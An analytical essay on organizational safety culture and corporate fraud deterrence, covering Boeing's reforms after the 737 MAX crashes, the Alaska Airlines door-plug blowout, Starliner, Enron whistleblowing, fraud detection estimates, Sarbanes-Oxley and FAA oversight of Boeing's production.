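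Researchers often model organizational forgetting as a stock of experience that shrinks every year unless new events add to it. If an organization retains 80% of a lesson each year, about half is left after three years and 11% after ten. People who remember an accident leave, and their successors may see an old precaution as an unnecessary expense.

In 2015, Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler used evidence from the drug industry to describe a cycle of learning and forgetting. A serious error makes a company concentrate on safety. As time passes without another error, the company gives more attention to other goals, until the next one starts the cycle again. Safety spending is easy to cut because people don't see the accidents it prevents.

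Near misses could remind people of the danger, but only if people recognize them. Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found in 2016 that American airlines became safer after near misses that seemed obviously dangerous, but not after those that seemed harmless.

Boeing lost much of its experience after the MAX was grounded. It stopped hiring, and many older workers left during the pandemic. From 2022 it hired quickly, often taking people who had never worked in manufacturing. The head of the 737 programme told the NTSB that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from about 50% to between 25% and 30% over the previous decade.

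### Boeing's reforms after the crashes

In 2019 Boeing's board set up a permanent safety committee and had all the company's engineers report to the chief engineer rather than to the managers of individual businesses. Boeing also launched Speak Up, an online channel for confidential reports. In 2020 the board gave itself the power to take back bonuses from executives whose misconduct or negligent supervision compromised safety. The next year Boeing appointed its first chief aerospace safety officer.

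Boeing was also building a safety management system, a formal process for finding hazards, assessing them and checking that the remedies work. When the FAA asked in 2009 about requiring such systems, Boeing replied that the benefits for its own safety and compliance "are expected to be small". In its 2015 settlement with the FAA, Boeing promised to introduce one, and the system began operating in June 2021. When workers opened the door plug in September 2023, the system was still not fully in place on the 737 production line.

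The reforms did not quickly reassure the Boeing employees who make safety findings for the FAA. In a survey the FAA conducted between May and July 2021, 35% raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence, though it was unclear how many people had answered or how well they represented the rest. According to Levin's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*, an FAA official wrote that Boeing's culture "appears to hamper" these employees from communicating openly with the agency. One engineer said that design staff "don't listen and keep pushing".

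### The expert panel

After the crashes, Congress ordered an independent review of Boeing's safety processes. Experts from NASA, the FAA and elsewhere conducted more than 250 interviews at Boeing and the FAA, and read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents and the results of seven surveys. Their February 2024 report, which the FAA published, has 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

The panel found that senior managers and other employees had very different views of Boeing's safety culture. Many employees did not know about the company's safety programmes or their purpose. Boeing wrote its procedures to satisfy regulators, but the average employee could not tell what to do from reading them. One revision of its main manual described the changes only as "Major Rewrite".

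Employees did not trust Speak Up to keep them anonymous, and they often did not hear what had happened to their reports. Most preferred to tell their manager. A good manager might solve the problem, but the panel could not confirm that anyone recorded these concerns or followed up on them. A manager who set an employee's pay could also investigate that employee's report.

Boeing had moved the engineers who make findings for the FAA into a separate reporting line. The panel thought this had reduced opportunities for interference, but managers could still punish an engineer through salary decisions or the rankings that decide who is furloughed first. Some engineers said they had barely met their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Boeing could not show the panel any measurements of whether the changes were working.

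Boeing's bonuses gave executives only a weak incentive to improve product safety. For 2022, product safety accounted for about 5 of the 116 points in the formula for their annual award. An executive who received $1 million would have earned about $43,000 of it for safety.

Some of the panel's evidence is less damning than it sounds. An employee who can't define "just culture", one of Reason's terms for treating honest mistakes fairly, may still report every safety problem they find. The panel also relied mainly on interviews, and some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. Its findings about pay and reporting lines are stronger because they rest on how Boeing was organized.

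### Four missing bolts

The door plug arrived at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, already installed in the side of the aircraft. Nearby rivets needed repair, and on the morning of 18 September 2023 someone opened the plug to give the repair crew access. Opening it required removing four bolts that stopped it from sliding upward.

Boeing's rules required a written record whenever workers removed a part they had already approved. That record would have prompted an inspection after someone reinstalled the part, but nobody created it. Opening a door plug was unusual work, and the employee who normally did it was on leave. None of the four other door-team members the NTSB interviewed had ever opened one.

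Someone closed the plug the following evening, when no one from the door team was on duty. Employees texting about the cabin interior shared a photograph that showed at least three of the bolts missing. Workers then covered the plug with an interior panel. The inspector who approved the finished repair checked the paperwork but did not look at the aircraft.

Over later flights, the plug moved upward by fractions of an inch. On 5 January 2024 it blew out as Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 climbed through 14,830 feet. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries.

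For at least ten years, Boeing had known about problems with its rules for removing parts. It revised them 11 times between 2013 and 2023, until they ran to more than 50 pages and listed more exceptions than cases in which they applied. From 2018 to 2023, Boeing disclosed or the FAA raised 16 cases of actual or suspected violations involving the rules. Boeing sent staff 12 alerts about them between 2020 and 2023, and received 35 Speak Up reports about them between January 2019 and April 2024. In June 2023 it began a formal assessment of the risk, but had not finished it when the plug blew out.

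The NTSB blamed the accident on Boeing's failure to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. Jennifer Homendy, who led the agency, said the deficiencies "should have been evident" to Boeing and the FAA, according to CBS News.

The NTSB could not determine whether a poor safety culture had contributed. Several factory workers described pressure to meet deadlines, but most thought it normal, and none said anyone had pushed them to do work beyond their ability. Some feared reprisals for reporting problems. The agency planned a wider survey for October 2024 but postponed it because of a strike, then decided the answers would no longer describe conditions in September 2023. It recommended that the FAA appoint an independent panel to examine Boeing's safety culture.

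### What Boeing's own figures can show

Boeing says its culture has improved since the accident. Its best evidence is an annual survey of the employees who act for the FAA. An outside company ran the 2024 survey under FAA oversight, according to Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025).

| Year | Who commissioned the survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
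| 2016 | Boeing | Undue pressure | 39% |
| 2021 | FAA | Conflicts of interest or a lack of independence | 35% |
| 2022 | Boeing | Interference in the past 12 months | 13.9% |
| 2023 | Boeing | Interference in the past 12 months | 12.1% |
| 2024 | Boeing | Interference in the past 12 months | 8.9% |

The apparent drop between 2021 and 2022 may come mostly from a change in the survey question. The last three figures are easier to compare, and they suggest real progress. But only 67% of the roughly 900 people who received the 2024 survey answered it. About 54 of the 600 respondents reported interference. If 19% of the people who didn't respond had also experienced interference, the true figure would be about 12%, the same as the reported figure for 2023. Employees who fear retaliation may be especially reluctant to answer a survey their employer commissioned.

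Speak Up reports rose by 220% between 2023 and 2024, which Boeing interprets as a sign of growing trust. The company had stopped assigning reports to the reporting employee's direct manager and had begun showing employees how their cases were progressing. Both changes addressed the panel's criticisms.

But the number of reports depends on how many problems exist as well as on people's willingness to report them. Suppose a factory has 1,000 defects and workers report 100. If reports rise to 320, workers may have become more willing to speak up, or the factory may now have 3,200 defects. A better measure would be the share of defects found by inspectors that workers had already reported. A rise from 10% to 30% would be good evidence of trust.

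Boeing also surveys its whole workforce. In November 2025, 79% said they were proud to work there, up 12 percentage points in nine months, according to Boeing's *Culture change continues to gain momentum* (2026). Boeing's *Employee pride rebounds with more work to do* (2026) reports that answers to every repeated question had improved, but that employees still wanted leaders to be more visible and teams to work better together. Pride is a poor measure of safety. The earlier survey took place soon after a seven-week strike and large job cuts, so morale might have recovered whether or not the factories became safer.

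Self-reported measures are most useful for showing whether employees feel able to speak up, but they can't show whether someone then fixes the problem. To show that, Boeing would need evidence such as fewer missing removal records in the unannounced audits it began at five commercial aircraft sites in January 2025.

### Starliner

A failure in Boeing's space business came closest to the pattern Vaughan described. In June 2024 its Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station on a test flight planned to last 8 to 14 days. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached, and for a time it couldn't move forward. The crew docked after four of the thrusters recovered. NASA sent Starliner back empty in September, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

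On 19 February 2026 NASA released the results of an independent investigation, which blamed hardware failures, inadequate testing, "leadership missteps, and cultural breakdowns". NASA classified the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. That category also includes any accident that causes more than $2 million in damage, so the classification does not mean that the flight was as serious a failure as Challenger.

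Thrusters had also failed on both of Starliner's earlier flights, which carried no crew. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, an account of the 312-page report, the investigations of those flights often stopped before finding the cause. NASA and Boeing knew before the first flight, in 2019, that the thrusters might get hotter than their tests allowed for. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the problem.

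People did speak up this time, though with difficulty. One of the 66 people the investigators interviewed said that arguing against the prevailing view felt like "pushing a rock uphill". Some believed they had to prove that Starliner was too unsafe to bring the crew home, when Boeing should have had to prove that it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same demand the night before Challenger's launch. According to the report, leaders at both NASA and Boeing communicated "a posture of risk acceptance" (quoted in Roberto, 2026).

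Yet NASA did not bring the crew home in Starliner, so the doubters prevailed in the decision that mattered most.

The Space Review lists the investigators' three root causes: NASA's hands-off management of the contract, Boeing's poor engineering of the thrusters as part of the whole spacecraft, and NASA's desire to have two companies able to carry crews. After the first test flight, NASA had announced that it would assess Boeing's workplace culture before astronauts flew, but the cultural problem among the root causes was in NASA's own programme.

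Starliner is limited evidence about Boeing's reforms, because a different division built it and much of its design predates the MAX crashes. It does show that people can become used to a fault even when they are not motivated by profit. NASA wanted a second spacecraft as a safety precaution, in case the first became unavailable.

### Unseen danger or silence

A larger fine can't deter people who don't recognize the danger. In Vaughan's account of Challenger, the managers didn't recognize it, and Teal said he didn't when he approved the MCAS redesign. Whoever closed the door plug may not have either, because they could have assumed that a colleague would install the bolts later.

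In a large company, though, some people may see a problem that others miss. The person who closed the plug may not have known about the missing bolts, but Boeing's managers knew that workers often failed to follow the rules for removing parts. A heavier penalty might have persuaded executives to simplify the rules or slow production until new workers had enough training. The penalty would have had to be for breaking those rules, because few executives would have foreseen this particular accident.

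Employees who see a danger are influenced more by the consequences of speaking up than by the size of the company's fine. Suppose an engineer values preventing a defect at 10 and sees a 10% chance that a report will lead to action, but also a 5% chance of retaliation, which would do the engineer 40 in harm. The expected benefit of reporting is 1 and the expected harm is 2, so the engineer stays silent. If the chance of action rises to 30%, the expected benefit becomes 3 and the engineer reports the defect. Preventing retaliation would have the same effect. A larger fine would help only if it made managers more willing to act on reports or less able to punish the people who report.

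This favours Hopkins's approach, because a company can change who investigates a report and who sets an engineer's pay more easily than it can change what people believe. The panel's interviews also show the limits of such changes, since some engineers still reported in practice to their old supervisor after they had formally been given a new one.

Punishing individuals can make dangers harder to find. In 2001 Denmark protected air traffic controllers from punishment for most mistakes they reported themselves. Controllers filed about 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. This protection doesn't have to cover people who lie to a regulator or deliberately break the rules. At Renton, a team leader feared reprisals as Boeing tried to find out who had opened the door plug. The NTSB never established who opened or closed it, and noted that fear of punishment could have discouraged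 anyone who knew from telling investigators.

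## Detection, inspection and the laws passed after each scandal

Enron published false accounts for four years before it admitted them, and investigators learned how Boeing had deceived the FAA only after two aircraft had crashed. Other frauds may never be discovered, so the chance of detection is very hard to measure.

### How much fraud goes undetected

Andersen's collapse gave researchers a way to estimate it. About a fifth of large listed US companies used Andersen in 2001. They all had to find a new auditor, while journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) searched among them for the next Enron. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared how often fraud came to light at these companies and at others. They started from a simple relationship:

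share of companies caught = share committing fraud × chance of detection

Researchers can observe only the share of companies caught committing fraud. They can estimate the normal chance of detection by assuming that fraud is equally common among Andersen's former clients and other companies, and that the extra scrutiny of the former clients exposes all of their fraud. If 9% of the former clients and 3% of the other companies are caught, the normal chance of detection is 3/9, or one in three.

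The study covered 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. It counted frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Because they had already begun, the companies could not have avoided them in anticipation of the scrutiny. The published totals and ratios imply these counts:

| Measure of fraud | Former Andersen clients caught | Other companies caught | Implied chance of detection |
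|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud that auditors exposed | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
| Securities fraud lawsuits | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |
| SEC accounting cases | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |

The researchers' best estimate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. It combines the first two measures, because a new auditor is well placed to find false accounts but not offences such as price-fixing. The first measure rests on so few cases that its estimate would have been 41% if new auditors had exposed five frauds at Andersen's former clients instead of seven.

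In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. If only 33% of frauds are detected, the total was about 10%, with an interval of 7% to 14%. Using the 47% detection rate for lawsuits would reduce the total to about 7%. "Fraud" here means an allegation that a company settled for at least $3 million, so no court had decided whether anyone meant to deceive. By the loosest measure, 41% of companies misstated their accounts in a way that was more than a clerical error.

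The estimate depends on the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse on any of eight measures between 1998 and 2000. Between 2004 and 2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded, the difference in how often the two groups were caught was not statistically significant. If Andersen's clients had been 1.5 times as likely as other companies to commit fraud, the chance of detection would be 50%.

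The other assumption, that scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, is almost certainly false. If it exposed only 80% of them, the normal chance of detection would be about 27%. Errors in the two assumptions would shift the estimate in opposite directions, so one in three is a reasonable figure but not a firm limit.

Even if only one in three frauds is caught, fraud appears to lose money for the average company. A company that inflates its value by $1 has a two-in-three chance of keeping the dollar, for an expected gain of 67 cents. If it is caught, it gives up that dollar and loses another $3.08, on the average that Karpoff, Lee and Martin calculated, for an expected loss of $1.03. That average comes from companies that were caught, whose frauds may have been unusually large. Still, the calculation suggests that fraud mainly tempts managers who can sell their shares or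 collect a bonus before anyone finds out.

### Who exposes fraud

In an earlier study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009 manuscript, published in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each case to work out who first exposed it, and found that auditors and the SEC had exposed only 17% of the frauds.

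| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Regulators outside the financial markets | 13% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Financial analysts and short sellers exposed many of the remaining cases. When the researchers gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements, the share exposed by journalists rose to 24%.

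Employees often learn of a fraud simply by doing their jobs, while the SEC has to go looking for it. Money also seems to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for other industry characteristics, although false medical bills may also be easier for ordinary staff to spot. The employees in the study who won False Claims Act cases received an average of $46.7 million.

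Most people who expose fraud get much less. Auditors who did so were more likely to lose the client, with no significant evidence that they gained new ones. Journalists tended to find better jobs. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. This figure relies on the employees' own accounts, but the sample also omits people who expected such treatment and kept quiet.

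### Watkins's memo

Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal*, rather than Sherron Watkins, with exposing Enron. In September 2000, the newspaper published an article questioning the profits that energy traders were recording on long-term contracts. Jim Chanos, a short seller, read the article and began betting against Enron that November.

Watkins's warning stayed inside the company. She met Kenneth Lay on 22 August 2001 and gave him a longer memo about Fastow's partnerships. She advised him not to let Vinson & Elkins investigate, because the law firm had worked on some of the deals. Lay gave it the job anyway, on the understanding that it would not second-guess Andersen's accounting. On 15 October the firm reported that it saw no need for a wider investigation. The next day Enron announced the $544 million charge.

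Two days after Watkins met Lay, a lawyer at the firm advised Enron on the risks of dismissing her and noted that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers. Enron kept her and moved her to another department. Watkins later testified that Fastow had wanted her fired and had taken her computer. Congressional investigators made her letter public in January 2002, six weeks after the bankruptcy.

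By August 2001 it was probably too late to save Enron, but if Watkins had gone to the SEC, she might have kept people from losing money on Enron shares they bought that autumn. She would have risked her career with little legal protection and no prospect of a reward.

### Employees who raised concerns at Boeing

The Boeing employees who questioned MCAS in 2015 and 2016 also kept their concerns inside the company. Ed Pierson, the factory supervisor who had suggested halting production, retired in August 2018. He wrote to Boeing's chief executive after the Lion Air crash, and to its board in February 2019, less than three weeks before the second crash. He was worried about rushed work at the factory, not MCAS, so acting on his letters might not have prevented the second crash unless Boeing had also grounded the MAX.

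John Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina, took his concerns to the authorities. In 2017 the FAA confirmed part of what he had reported, finding that Boeing had lost track of at least 53 defective parts. Barnett also complained to the Labor Department that managers had harassed him and blocked his career for raising problems. Boeing denied retaliating, and the department sided with the company. Barnett appealed, and was still giving evidence in the case when he killed himself in March 2024, seven years after filing it. In 2025 Boeing settled a lawsuit brought by his family.

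Barnett's case shows how slow legal protection can be, even for someone whose safety concerns the regulator partly confirmed. An internal channel such as Boeing's Speak Up is faster, but the company still makes the decision.

### Protection and rewards

After Enron, Congress tried to help whistleblowers with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act made it illegal for a public company to punish an employee for reporting suspected fraud, and it required boards to accept anonymous complaints about accounting. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protection affected who exposed fraud. The legal scholar Richard Moberly found that only 3.6% of employees who sought the act's protection in the first three years won at the initial stage.

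In 2010 Congress required the SEC to reward people whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. The reward is 10% to 30% of the money the agency collects. The SEC has since paid more than $2 billion, including $279 million to one person in 2023.

Philip Berger and Heemin Lee tested whether the new whistleblower rewards deterred fraud. Some companies already faced whistleblower suits under state laws because state pension funds owned their shares, so the rewards changed less for them. Berger and Lee estimated that fraud fell by 12% to 22% at the other companies, relative to this group. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result is better evidence for rewards than anyone has found for protecting whistleblowers alone.

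Rewards work best for large frauds. Suppose an employee sees a 50% chance that reporting will cost $1 million in future pay, and a 20% chance that the SEC will act. If the SEC would pay 20% of the penalty, the penalty must exceed $12.5 million before reporting is worth the financial risk.

Aviation safety has no comparable reward scheme, but car safety does. Under a law Congress passed in 2015, US regulators paid more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer who reported safety defects. A Boeing engineer could qualify for an SEC reward only if the company had also misled investors. Boeing's $200 million SEC penalty in 2022 was large enough to qualify an employee for a reward if the employee's information had led to it.

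### What reduces corporate crime

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 results from 58 studies to compare the effects of laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy (such as inspections) and combinations of these. Among the single measures, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and not in every type of study. Combined measures had a consistent effect on both companies and individuals. The researchers recommended regular inspections, along with efforts to educate and cooperate with industry.

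The finding about regulatory policy is fragile. In their 2014 review, Simpson and colleagues found that regulatory policy had a consistent effect on individuals but not on companies. They also found that laws had a modest effect, but only in studies that compared companies or places at a single point in time. Such studies can mislead, because places where businesses already behave well may also pass stricter laws.

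Four members of the team later questioned whether researchers should pool these studies. *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018) argues that researchers use "corporate crime" to mean many different things, whereas a pooled average assumes that the studies measure the same thing. If inspections reduced illegal pollution by 20% and had no effect on price-fixing, the average, a 10% reduction, would be wrong for both.

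Lessons from successful combined measures are also hard to apply. If a regulator increases inspections, raises fines and trains managers in the same year, a fall in offences does not show which of these worked.

### Random inspections and public penalties

For about ten years from 1996, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some businesses in hazardous industries to inspect. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these businesses with 409 similar, eligible businesses that the agency did not choose. In their 2012 study, inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. They found no sign that inspected businesses lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

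Because the businesses were selected at random, this is unusually strong evidence that inspections prevent harm, but it does not show why. The businesses may have feared a fine at the next inspection, or they may have learned from the inspector about dangers they had missed. The second explanation would matter for cases like the MAX, in which some people did not recognize the danger.

Johnson then studied publicity. In 2009 the federal workplace safety agency began issuing a press release whenever it proposed a penalty above a certain amount, usually $40,000. Businesses with penalties just above and just below the cutoff had probably behaved much alike, but only those above it would appear in the news, so Johnson compared what happened around the two groups.

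Matthew Johnson's "Regulation by Shaming" (2020) found that a press release from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) about one workplace's safety violations reduced violations by 73% at other workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres. OSHA would have needed about 210 more inspections to achieve the same improvement. Employers seemed to respond because they feared how their workers would react, and the effect was stronger where unions were stronger. This is direct evidence of general deterrence, since the workplaces that improved were not the ones OSHA had penalized.

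The effect might be smaller in aircraft manufacturing, because Boeing has no American rival in large passenger jets, though its suppliers could still learn from a public penalty. The FAA announced a proposed $3.1 million fine against Boeing in September 2025, but Boeing's payment in January 2026 was not announced. *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan, 2026) reported it eight months later. The September announcement may have had most of the effect, since Johnson's press releases also publicized penalties that were only proposed.

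### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, days after the telecoms company WorldCom had filed an even larger bankruptcy than Enron's. Many of its provisions respond directly to what happened at Enron:

- Andersen had sold advice to the company it audited. The Act stops auditors from selling most consulting services to their audit clients, and a new board inspects audit firms.
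- Lay had abused a credit line from Enron. The Act bans most company loans to executives.
- Andersen's staff had shredded documents. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation now carries up to 20 years in prison.
- Enron's leaders said they had not known that the accounts were false. Chief executives and chief financial officers must now certify their company's accounts, and face up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying false ones.

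The Act also requires managers to assess their company's internal controls, the checks meant to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. At larger companies, the auditor must test those controls too.

Executives who certify false accounts can go to prison, but only if prosecutors prove that they knew the accounts were false. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged under this rule. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to a huge accounting fraud, but in 2005 a jury acquitted Scrushy of every charge.

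There is some evidence that accounting improved. Dyck and colleagues report that after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, the share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24%, and the share exposed by the SEC rose from 5% to 10%. They link the increase for auditors to a new auditing standard from October 2002, and the search for fraud at Andersen's former clients may also have contributed.

Securities fraud may have become less common after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. In 2000 and 2001, 4.8% of large companies were committing a fraud that later came to light, compared with 2.3% in 2004 and early 2005. But companies start more frauds in booms, and the technology boom had ended before the Act passed, so the Act may not have caused the drop.

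A 2008 study by Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys suggests that after 2002 some managers manipulated profits less through accounting estimates and more through business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Such decisions are usually legal, but they can cost shareholders more than a misleading estimate would.

### What the Act costs

Companies spent an average of $3.8 million a year on complying with the Act, or $19.9 billion for all 5,226 listed companies in 2004. Dyck and colleagues calculated how much fraud the Act would have to prevent to justify this cost. They estimated that a detected fraud costs shareholders 25% of a company's value and an undetected one about 11%, which averages nearly 16% with a third of frauds detected. US companies were worth $16 trillion in total, so reducing the share of companies committing fraud by one percentage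 point would save about $25 billion. A fall from 10% to just over 9% would cover the cost of compliance.

The 11% figure is the weakest part of the calculation. It comes from the poor share returns of companies whose accounts looked suspicious, and such companies may do badly for other reasons. If undetected fraud cost shareholders nothing, the Act would need to reduce fraud by about 1.5 percentage points. That reduction is still plausible, but no one has shown that the Act achieved it.

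The internal-control rules are a heavier burden for small companies, because part of the cost of complying is the same whatever a company's size. In a 2010 study, Peter Iliev compared companies just above and just below the $75 million threshold at which the rules first applied. He found that the rules led companies to report profits more cautiously but reduced the market value of small companies overall.

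Congress and the SEC have since loosened these rules:

- In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares from the auditor's test of internal controls.
- In 2012 it exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years.
- In 2020 the SEC extended the exemption to many companies with annual revenue below $100 million.

In 2025 the House voted to abolish the board that inspects audit firms and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the proposal.

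The first exemption probably cost investors more than it saved. Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay estimated in 2017 that small companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014 but lost $719 million in profits because they failed to fix weak controls.

Leslie Caldwell, the former Enron prosecutor, credits the prosecutions with transforming corporate compliance. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is at least as likely an explanation, because it required companies to build and test controls whether or not their executives feared prison. A bigger compliance department does not necessarily mean less fraud, and Boeing's new department did not stop the company from breaching its 2021 deferred prosecution agreement.

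### The aircraft certification law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, 21 months after the second MAX crash. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, as MCAS did. The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond before delegating approval of a critical system. It must also approve each new employee a manufacturer chooses to act on the FAA's behalf. The Act protects those employees from interference and extends whistleblower protection to manufacturers' staff. It also created the expert panel that later criticized Boeing's safety culture.

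These rules directly address how the FAA lost track of MCAS, but the penalties are weaker. A manufacturer that knowingly hides safety-critical information faces a civil fine of up to $1 million per violation, a tiny fraction of what Boeing saved by avoiding simulator training. The Act therefore relies more on the FAA discovering concealment than on fines to deter it.

The FAA was slow to carry out the Act. It did not tell manufacturers how to report interference with their authorized employees until September 2022, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024). Boeing took until June 2023 to publish rules that the FAA accepted. Before the rules were published, Boeing took almost six months, on average, to tell the FAA about an allegation. Afterwards it took no more than seven days, but it still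 left out details the FAA needed to judge Boeing's investigations.

Further delays followed at the FAA. The inspector general reviewed 34 allegations of undue pressure. The FAA had closed 14 of them, after an average of 335 days, and the other 20 had been open for an average of more than 454 days. An employee deciding whether to report a manager might reasonably expect nothing to happen for a year.

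The Act also required manufacturers to adopt safety management systems. The FAA issued the rule in April 2024 and gave companies until May 2027 to comply. Boeing already had such a system, but the FAA had formally audited it only once, in June 2021. Boeing kept violations found by its factory quality system out of the safety system, so the people running the safety system could not learn from them.

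Congress loosened one of the Act's requirements before it took effect. The Act required new airliners certified after 27 December 2022 to have the kind of modern warning system that the MAX lacked. Boeing had not finished certifying the smallest and largest versions of the MAX, and said that changing them would make their cockpits different from those of other MAX jets. Congress exempted both versions that December and in return required two safety improvements across the whole MAX fleet, including a computed check on the angle-of-attack sensors.

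The exemption had some justification. Pilots who switch between versions benefit from similar cockpits, and the sensor check addresses the cause of the crashes more directly than a modern warning system would. But Boeing had again avoided installing such a system, partly by citing the MAX's similarity to older aircraft.

The FAA approved the two versions slowly. It certified the smaller MAX 7 in August 2026, according to AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate*. It cleared the way for the MAX 10 to enter service that October, after thousands of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines* (2026). Boeing had planned to deliver the MAX 10 in 2020. Closer scrutiny explains some of the delay, but Boeing also had to redesign an engine de-icing system that could overheat.

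### Why hundreds of audits missed Boeing's problems

In the three fiscal years to September 2023, the FAA carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing's 737 and 787 production and suppliers, though its own rules required at least 54. Production problems persisted, and the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General blamed the way the FAA chose what to inspect.

Final assembly of the two aircraft involves more than 6,800 processes. FAA inspectors largely chose which to audit, often favouring work they knew from earlier jobs, and kept no complete record of which they had covered. They rarely visited outside the first shift on weekdays, although Boeing did some tasks only at other times. The Alaska Airlines door plug, for example, was closed in the evening. Even if 300 audits over three years had each examined a different assembly process, the FAA would have covered only about 4%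 of the total.

The way Boeing does some of its own inspections also weakens them. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) reported that workers in parts of Boeing's factories are allowed to inspect their own work. The FAA acknowledged that this appeared to be a conflict of interest.

An inspection can prevent harm only if it covers the dangerous work, so the California experiment does not show that every increase in inspections will work.

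### Limits on production

On 24 January 2024, less than three weeks after the door-plug blowout, the FAA barred Boeing from increasing MAX production beyond 38 aircraft a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. In May 2026 it approved 47, according to *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026).

A production limit can cost Boeing far more than an FAA fine. Moody's once estimated that Boeing earned $12 million to $15 million on each aircraft. At that rate, the limit of 38 aircraft a month would have postponed $48 million to $60 million of profit a month if Boeing could otherwise have built 42. The limit also gives managers a reason to improve quality, because better quality allows them to build more. But it cost Boeing little at first, because quality problems and a strike kept production below 38 a month for most of 2024.

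The same was true in late 2026, when Boeing was struggling to raise production from 42 aircraft a month to 47. Boeing blamed delays in making wings and said it would not rush, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026). Boeing is also preparing a new 737 production line. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that the FAA must finish auditing that line before Boeing can start delivering aircraft from it.

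### Returning the final check to Boeing

Authorized Boeing employees used to issue the airworthiness certificate that each new aircraft needs before delivery. The FAA took back this task for the MAX in November 2019 and for the 787 in February 2022.

FAA managers first moved to return it in August 2023. One official had seen "a steady improvement" in quality, but in the agency's own data, the average number of problems per 737 inspection had risen by nearly three between December 2020 and July 2023, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General. Inspectors may have become more thorough, but the figures were not evidence that quality had improved. The managers also did not know about the open investigations into undue pressure. The request was still awaiting approval when the door plug blew out.

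The inspector general asked the FAA what standard Boeing would have to meet. The FAA could not produce one, but agreed to set specific and measurable criteria.

In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the agency issuing them in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). This was a sensible test because both were inspecting aircraft from the same factories. After eight months of similar findings, the FAA returned the task to Boeing in full from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

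Similar findings are encouraging, but both sets of inspectors could have missed the same problems. Boeing also knew that the FAA was comparing the results, so its managers had an unusually strong reason not to interfere. FAA managers had told the inspector general that authorized employees are most likely to face pressure at this final inspection, because it is the last step before delivery. That pressure may return now that the comparison has ended.

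The best argument for the change is that the final inspection comes too late to find many defects. FAA staff were responsible for certifying every new MAX when Boeing delivered the Alaska Airlines jet in October 2023, and the missing bolts were behind an interior panel. The FAA says it will use the time saved to inspect aircraft earlier in production, when an inspector might have seen the open door plug. The benefit depends on whether the agency has become better at choosing what to inspect.

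On 20 November 2026, the inspector general announced an audit of the FAA's recently revised method of assessing risk at manufacturers, and of how the agency checks manufacturers' control of their suppliers in the United States and abroad (airliners.de, *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*, 2026). The FAA said it would cooperate fully. The inspector general's last audit of the agency's supplier oversight, in 2008, found that 20 of 21 suppliers did not fully meet requirements (Flight Safety Foundation, 2008).
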